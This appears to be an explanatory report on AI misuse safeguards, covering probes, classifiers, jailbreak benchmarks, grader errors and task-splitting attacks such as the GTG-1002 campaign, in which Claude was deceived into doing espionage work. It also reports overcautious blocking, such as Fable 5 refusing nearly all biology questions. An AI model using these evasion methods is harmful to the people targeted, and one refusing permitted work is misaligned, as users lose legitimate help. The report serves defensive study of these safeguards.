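Some evidence suggests that the final system's layers fail on different attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results give some support to the three-layer calculation, but the probe and the classifiers learned from examples generated under the same constitution and could share its gaps.

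Anthropic suggests that internal signals are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's answers. That may be true of these probes, but Nasr and colleagues' tailored attacks defeated circuit breakers, which also work on internal representations, every time.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request, with similar overall accuracy. These probes examine what the user sends but not the model's answers.

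Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short malicious request inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. Such a probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. The researchers' preferred design averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, and missed 3%. Using the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to trigger one. One variant that used the individual highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

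The preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used well-known jailbreaks, but 42% of attacks in a test that the researchers call adaptive red-teaming. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each malicious request once as part of a story, without any feedback from the probe. A person who revised the story after each block might get past the probe even more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier, did better than the probe but still missed 21% of the same rewritten requests.

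Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs less than using Gemini alone and may improve accuracy. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so their probes are better suited to screening ordinary traffic cheaply than to stopping someone who is trying to evade them.

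### False alarms

Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack when they chose thresholds. This weighting seems reasonable given how rare attacks are.

Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier flags 95% of the malicious conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the flagged conversations would be malicious.

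Whether that is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to a flag. Interrupting 10,000 harmless conversations out of 10 million is a minor nuisance, but closing 10,000 accounts would be a serious failure. A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it confirmed 95% of the genuine flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 genuine flags and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to review. Anthropic's 2026 system works this way. Its probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

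Monitoring accounts as well as single conversations helps more. At the same illustrative rates, a harmless user who has 100 conversations can expect 0.1 flags, while an attacker who makes 20 attempts can expect 19. Anthropic describes this kind of monitoring, in which staff look more closely at users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. The red-teaming results above don't include its effect, so they may understate how hard it is to attack the full service for long.

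However, false alarms don't fall evenly on users, and those most affected are often working to prevent the harms these safeguards target. A toxicologist's questions may trigger a classifier every week for the same reason, making the account look much like an attacker's. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, their preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless requests about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the same cybersecurity requests.

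### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic had to confront this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive work because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

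| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
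| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs and malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

In the second category, a classifier that works from the conversation alone cannot always distinguish misuse from legitimate work. Security firms routinely break into clients' networks with permission, and their requests can match an intruder's word for word. The difference is who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed, and users can lie about both.

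In the third category, Anthropic blocks many requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin. A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. Blocking every request that doesn't look clearly safe catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. The margin also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier may reach nothing worse than routine defensive tasks. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

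When the classifiers block a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This makes false alarms less disruptive and a wide margin easier to justify. It also means the safeguard mainly restricts access to the abilities that the stronger model adds. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic says separate ones cover some related activities.

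Fable 5 launched with an even wider safety margin for biology, blocking almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report what share the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separation of harmful from harmless requests and how much from a narrower safety margin.

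### Rapid response

Developers can accept that some jailbreaks will work and try to limit how long they work. In an approach called rapid response, a developer detects a new jailbreak, generates many variations on it, retrains a classifier on them and deploys the new version. Retraining a small classifier is much quicker than retraining the main model.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of training an input filter from one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. For each of six kinds, a language model wrote about 1,000 variations of the example, and the researchers trained the filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. The experiment assumed that the developer could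 recognise harmful answers after sending them, which may be the hardest part in practice.

Detectors miss more jailbreaks over time unless they are updated. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023, in date order. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. After the first month, the detector learned from its own labels without further human help.

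Retraining the detector each week worked because jailbreaks shared online changed gradually, so each version recognised most of the next week's attacks. Retraining fails against a completely new method, because the detector labels the attack harmless and is then trained on that label. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that separates the suspected jailbreak from the question it accompanies, attaches the jailbreak to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This monitor missed more attacks overall than the weekly detector but caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The study covers attackers who reuse public jailbreaks, not those who design attacks against the detector.

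Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5, a deployed model, identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from reporting. By 30 June 2026, three weeks after the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The model was offline for most of those three weeks. The new classifier also raises more false alarms on routine coding. If every patch broadened what the classifiers block in this way, legitimate users would gradually lose more of the service, unless developers also spent time narrowing it again, as Anthropic did for biology.

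A jailbreak works until the developer notices it, retrains the classifier and deploys the new version. With weekly retraining, a jailbreak that appears at a random time works for three and a half days on average even if the developer notices it at once, and noticing usually takes longer. A public jailbreak soon shows up in the logs because many people use it, and a researcher may report one for a reward, but someone who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly could keep using it for months.

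The damage done before a jailbreak is patched depends on the hazard. A criminal who needs a steady supply of malware has to find a new jailbreak after every patch, and each search risks exposing their account. Someone planning an attack with a biological weapon may need only one set of answers, and a patch that comes after they have it can only protect against later attackers.

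## Is protection even across hazards and developers?

Protection against misuse varies widely between developers, and many developers protect against some hazards much better than others. In July 2026, the same set of attacks produced hundreds of reusable jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others. Protection is often strongest against biological weapons, even in models that are otherwise easy to break. Differences among the other hazards are less clear, because the studies use different attacks and rely on automated graders that make mistakes.

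### One set of attacks, four developers

Developers mostly test their own safeguards, each with its own methods, so their published results can't be compared directly. To allow comparison, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which makes Grok.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques disguise the request, some give the model a persona or make a false claim of authority, and six are follow-up messages that press for more detail. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500. Every attack was static, meaning it did not change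 in response to the model's answers.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and half made the harmful purpose plain. The researchers first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tested it on the domain's full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of those 72 requests (75%).

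| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if any exist |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there are fewer separate weaknesses than that because the attacks reuse the same techniques. About 77% of the experienced red-teamer's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any particular model. Both sets of attacks did best in the same domains, so experience seems to have helped more with exploiting existing weak points than with finding new ones.

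The two zeros are good evidence that the models resist common, ready-made attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, also yielded no universal jailbreaks, so the result does not depend on a single release. But Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros are therefore consistent with outside experts having found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers.

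FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same techniques. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these techniques reliably gets it to give practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer could meet the standard, since competitors already use the necessary defences in their products. Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a developer could train a model to resist these 67 techniques and still leave it open to others. Several defences that researchers had tested only on fixed attacks had this weakness. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which would make it harder for such a model to pass.

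### What the prices mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by dividing what they had spent on a model by the number they had found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

An attacker who wants one dependable jailbreak would pay more, because they also have to test it. The researchers modelled someone who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. They also adjusted for near-duplicates, since an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten unrelated tricks. By this estimate, a cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

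If no attack works, the average cost has no value, because it would mean dividing by zero. The researchers instead calculated a lower bound from the 95% limit of about 3/n described earlier. If n random attacks all fail, an attacker drawing from the same pool would, with that confidence, need to try at least n/3 attacks on average, so

average cost ≥ c × n/3

where c is the average cost of testing one attack. With n at 1,000, the share of attacks that work is below 0.3% and the attacker should expect to test at least 333. The researchers put the corresponding cost at about $14,200.

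This is a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could spend far less. If exactly 0.3% of the attacks worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within 35 tries. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who use other techniques. The researchers give the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, so we can't use it to tell which of two unbroken models is safer.

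The prices are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on what each company charges for its model. Random attacks were about 3.5 times as likely to be universal against Grok 4.5 as against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the cost per jailbreak differed nearly fivefold. A developer could raise the cost of jailbreaking its model simply by charging customers more.

### The exception for biology

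Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, including the two for which it found one in every other domain. The table compares the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak with the share of jailbreak-free requests that each company's system blocked before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, Grok 4.5 | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol |
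|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 blocked every request in every domain. Google and SpaceXAI seem to have put most of their filtering effort into biology. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the red-teamer found at least about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3.

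Protection can work without blocking requests in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's system let through almost all the plain chemical requests, yet none of the attacks was universal in that domain, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped them. Partial blocking may also achieve little. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of chemical requests, but a dependable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 still cost less to find in that domain than in any other.

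Some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. The researchers put each of the 180 technical requests to each model ten times in plain form. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, seven of which concerned radiological or nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

The grading may exaggerate the advantage for biology. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automated grader had missed 20 of 60 harmful answers about biology, compared with 5 of 44 about cyberattacks. At those error rates, if an attack worked on all 72 requests in a domain, the grader would record about 48 successes in biology, too few to count as universal, and about 64 for cyberattacks. The threshold was therefore much harder to reach in biology. This doesn't explain Grok's improvement, since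 the same kind of grader recorded ten biological jailbreaks for the older model, and the blocking rates don't depend on the grader. But some attacks in biology may still work most of the time, even though no universal jailbreaks were recorded.

### Hazards beyond weapons and cyberattacks

Timm and colleagues suggest that a model with weak safeguards in these five domains probably has weak safeguards elsewhere, because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks. But a developer could protect these domains well and still neglect the rest of a hazard taxonomy.

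*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range. It takes harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with twelve hazards, and uses a model to rewrite them in unfamiliar literary or scholarly styles. For example, one style hides the request in a theological dispute, and another in bureaucratic language. In every style, the prompt includes an instruction for the target model to interpret the text. The attacker gets a single message and cannot adapt it.

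Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded about 4% of the time and the restyled ones about 55%. The least effective style, a stream-of-consciousness memoir, succeeded about 37% of the time, and the theological style about 65%.

Averaged over all the models, protection looked almost even. Galisai and colleagues grouped the hazards under three of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, leaving out loss of control, and the success rates were about 57% for CBRN weapons, 56% for cyber offence and 55% for harmful manipulation. The averages conceal large differences within individual models, as these success rates for restyled requests show:

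| Hazard | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% | 24% | 61% | 91% |
| Violent crimes | 2% | 27% | 84% | 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 4% | 23% | 61% | 65% |
| Non-violent crimes | 18% | 33% | 87% | 88% |
| Hate | 24% | 36% | 68% | 64% |
| Election advice | 31% | 43% | 93% | 81% |
| Financial advice | 35% | 35% | 73% | 61% |

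Claude Opus 4.6 resisted weapons requests best and financial ones worst, while DeepSeek V3.2 did the opposite. Averaging across such models hides these differences. Judging by the percentages, each model probably faced only about 45 weapons requests, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Uneven protection can be reasonable. Bad financial advice harms fewer people than a nerve agent does, and stricter filters on financial questions would inconvenience many more users. But Claude's score on weapons is not evidence that Anthropic protects equally well against the other hazards in the taxonomy.

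*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) includes loss of control. Its Systemic Risk Index uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks to score models out of 100 on each of the four EU risks, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The researchers posed each item in several ways: reworded, in a different tone, with a different framing, with a follow-up asking the model to reconsider, and in an invented workplace scenario. They then calculated an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's worst response to each item.

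The 18 models' worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below their averages. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the least, falling from 88 to 73, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, from 72 to 36. Some fall is inevitable, because the minimum of several results can't exceed their average. If a model had a 90% chance of passing an item under each of five independent conditions, it would average 90 but pass all five only 59% of the time. The worst case is still the better guide to misuse, since an attacker needs only one wording to work.

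The table gives the index's scores for six developers. They match the worst-case results for the developers' individual models.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 | 73 | 75 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 82 | 68 | 64 | 55 |
| xAI | 65 | 71 | 60 | 41 |
| Google | 61 | 52 | 53 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 24 | 39 | 35 |
| Mistral | 9 | 10 | 25 | 27 |

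Manipulation is by far the weakest area for the first four developers. DeepSeek and Mistral score higher on manipulation than on weapons, although their scores are low throughout. A likely explanation is that the first four have added protection for the most dangerous subjects on top of general safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar contrast in the restyling experiment.

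The manipulation scores are the least certain. When a person compared a sample of the altered items with the originals, 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Among simple rewordings of manipulation items, only half did. A low manipulation score may therefore partly reflect changes in the questions. The loss-of-control score differs from the others because it covers tendencies, such as deception and power-seeking, that could cause harm even if no user wanted the model to misbehave.

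MLCommons tested 39 text models on AILuminate's hazards under attack, using 1,200 prompts in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. According to the MLCommons overview, every model scored lower under attack than in the ordinary safety test. Scores fell by about 20% on average, and 35 of the models dropped to a lower grade. The declines were spread broadly across the hazards. MLCommons did not name the models, so the results show that the weakness is common but not which developers have dealt with it.

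### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the categories contain different requests. In the restyling experiment, "cyber offence" consists entirely of requests about privacy and intellectual property, not hacking, and "harmful manipulation" includes violent crime, self-harm and medical advice. The nearly equal rates of 55% to 57% are therefore weak evidence that models resist hacking and mass persuasion equally well. The cyber requests in FAR.AI's test concern malware, network intrusion and data theft, which are much closer to what the EU means by cyber offence.

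The way a model is attacked matters at least as much. On the Systemic Risk Index, xAI scores slightly higher than OpenAI for cyber offence, 71 to 68. In its own test, however, FAR.AI easily found cyber jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index mostly uses mild rewording and realistic scenarios, whereas FAR.AI combined several jailbreaking techniques in one prompt. Grok may be fairly reliable with people who make a dubious request during ordinary work and much less so with someone who sets out to break it. A company choosing an assistant for its staff would care more about the index's result, while a government worried about criminals would care more about FAR.AI's.

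The studies also count success differently. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on at least 75% of requests in a domain, while Galisai and colleagues count every harmful answer. If every attack on a model succeeded 40% of the time, FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks, but the model would score poorly in Galisai and colleagues' test.

The tests also differ in whether they reached a model or a complete product. Commercial services may include classifiers, which an open-weight model lacks unless its host adds them. Timm and colleagues recorded which requests the provider's system blocked in advance, so the special treatment of biology is visible in their data. Galisai and colleagues report only how the final response scored, as do Emmerson and colleagues. Their results can't show whether a developer's strength on weapons comes from the model or from a filter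 that the developer could switch off or that another version of the service might lack.

Settings can also shift the results. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high level of reasoning because they believed longer reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak, but they first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. If that belief is right, the lower setting would have put those two models at a slight disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better.

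### When automated graders are wrong

Language models graded nearly all the answers behind these figures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents evidence that such judges can be very unreliable on answers to jailbreaks. Its researchers tried five kinds of attack, including plain repeated requests, on four open-weight models. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The main test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average, and did worse on some combinations of attack and model.

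Attacks can make a model write in odd ways that are unfamiliar to a judge, and a rambling, harmless answer may contain enough alarming words to look like a successful attack. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, which is 22% by the paper's counts, although the paper swaps the percentages printed beside those counts.

The paper suggests correcting for such mistakes by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

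corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

Suppose attack A has a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 30%, while attack B has a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 70%. The corrected rates are 27% for A and 35% for B, so the order reverses. Similarly, in one of the paper's own comparisons, an attack that sends thousands of randomly altered copies of a request had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

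The more times an attacker tries, the more likely a judge is to record a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless answers has about a 63% chance of being recorded as a success. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first. If only 30% of flagged answers are harmful, a single one is probably a false alarm, but there is about an 83% chance that at least one of five is harmful. That figure assumes the judge's errors are independent, which they may not be, since an attack that misleads a judge once can do so again. Using several judges is not a reliable remedy either, because they were often unanimously wrong.

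The finding covers only answers that a judge had already flagged, which excludes the many obvious refusals that judges get right, so it does not mean that half of all published verdicts are wrong. The researchers also used older, specialised judges and no commercial models. More careful grading seems to do better. In the Systemic Risk Index, automated judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. FAR.AI's grader compared each answer with a list of the harmful details it would need to contain, and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers in the hand-checked sample. Since an attack must succeed on 54 of 72 requests to count as universal, a few false alarms could not have produced the hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. The grader also missed 24% of harmful answers, so the real number of jailbreaks may well be higher.

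The 55% success rate for restyled requests is less certain. Galisai and colleagues used a majority vote of three judges and told them to mark an answer as unsafe when in doubt. A bias toward marking answers unsafe can't alone explain the rise from 4%, because the same judges graded the plain requests. But the restyled prompts ask for literary or theological analysis, and the resulting answers may have been harder to judge.

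Grading errors can also hide a real difference. The MLCommons judge has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are shares of the truly harmful and truly harmless answers, and v is the true share of harmful answers, the judge will report

0.829v + 0.297(1 − v) = 0.297 + 0.532v

A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one about 30% of the time, and a real increase of 20 percentage points under attack would appear as an increase of about 11 points. MLCommons itself says that these error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions. The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often with and without a jailbreak, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

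### Robustness and refused requests

A model could top any of these rankings by refusing everything. FAR.AI did not test harmless requests, so its leaderboard doesn't show whether a safeguard is precise or blocks an entire subject. This limitation matters for Claude Fable 5, which launched with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both harmful and harmless requests. Experts at the company Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a harmless question on a similar topic. One pair consists of a request for a modern version of a famous robbery, including how to disable the alarms, and a question about what happened in the original. For each adversarial prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would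 contain. The risk score is the average percentage of these questions that the judges answer with yes, so it is not an attack success rate.

The models in that paper are now old, but they illustrate the trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, and refused 22% of the harmless questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78, and refused under 1%. A model that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones can improve on both measures. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Fortress*, which adds unpublished prompts, Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning had a risk score of 25 and refused only 2% of the harmless questions. But many of those questions are historical or educational, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a model refuses professional work that resembles misuse.

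FORTRESS also suggests that strong protection for biology is fairly recent. In 2025, Knight and colleagues found that biology was particularly difficult for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a risk score of 70 in that area. A year later, Google's system blocked nearly every plain biology request that FAR.AI sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but targeted work on one hazard does seem able to turn a model's weakest area into its strongest.

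One developer's improved protections do less for public safety if attackers can use another developer's model instead. When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful response to each prompt from any of the models they tested, the combined risk score was 89, higher than any single model's score.

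## Can people misuse AI without defeating a safeguard?

Yes, a person can split a harmful task into requests that no model should refuse, take the task to a less protected model, or run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Someone who owns or controls a model may face no safeguards. A developer could reduce jailbreak success rates to zero without preventing these kinds of misuse, because those rates measure little of them.

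### Splitting a task into harmless parts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as many honest applicants do. No single answer was harmful, and a model that refused such requests would be useless for job applications.

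A theory of this kind of misuse comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, who distinguish two kinds of opponent. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary tries to work out something forbidden from the model's answers, all of which may be permitted. Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p before talking to the model and q afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

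q × log(q / p)

If the conversation raises the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still almost certainly has the wrong answer. If every answer was permitted, the attack success rate would be zero in both cases.

A developer could limit the leakage by randomly declining to answer some questions, and declining more often when an answer could reveal more. But the same facts are useful to honest people, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that limits leakage this way also makes the model less useful.

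The attacker can also divide the work between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which a strong, well-protected model wrote ordinary programs and a weaker, more compliant one added security flaws to them. The strong model never received a harmful request. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with the intended flaw 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly capable. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded up to 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help.

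Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested later models on 50 biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-protected models usually refused. In the splitting attack, a small model broke each question into parts, sent them to the stronger model and combined the answers. The table shows how often each method got the correct answer.

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
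|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Splitting questions into parts had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks against GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48% of the parts. However, the gain is smaller than the table suggests because the questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. Choosing the correct option is also much easier than carrying out a biological attack.

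Splitting a task also has drawbacks for the attacker, who must know enough to divide it sensibly, or have a model that does, and to notice when an answer is wrong. The model adds little if the parts are facts that a search engine would supply. The method is most dangerous when the parts are difficult but ordinary, as in programming.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Attackers have used splitting in a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), the group used Claude to spy on and steal data from about 30 targets.

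The attackers used a program outside Claude to divide the operation into tasks that looked small and defensive, such as mapping a system. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers also posed as a cybersecurity company testing its defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work independently.

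The false identity makes GTG-1002 an imperfect example of misuse without a jailbreak. Deceiving a model about the purpose of a request can get past its refusals, and Paul, Weiss describes the deception as bypassing Claude's safety features. But the deception worked because the individual tasks were consistent with the false identity. Security companies do map their clients' systems, so a single such request gives a classifier little evidence of deception.

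Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the attackers were already at work when Anthropic noticed them. The account of this success also comes mainly from Anthropic, and no one can tell from one detected campaign how many others went unnoticed.

### Detecting a split task

A monitor that sees one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting a task split across several requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured this using AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

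They then extended the detector to cover a user's whole history. Checking only the latest requests works badly, because an attacker can follow the revealing ones with many ordinary questions. The researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asked a model whether they formed a pattern. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who mixed in enough ordinary requests could still cause a large increase in false alarms.

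Such a history is useful only if the attacker keeps one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks spread across several accounts. A weaker supervisor model divides a hacking exercise into what look like ordinary engineering jobs and gives each job to a separate GPT-5.2 agent. The supervisor solved none of the hardest exercises alone and 37–40% of them with the agents' help. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time, although it caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation.

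The team's own monitor works in stages:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system compares the request with groups of earlier ones from all accounts and adds it to the most similar groups.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or a group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the related requests together.
4. That model decides whether they belong to one harmful project and, if so, blocks the new request.

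Most requests never reach the last two stages, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The table compares the system with a standard monitor at two ratios of harmless to harmful conversations, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
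| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

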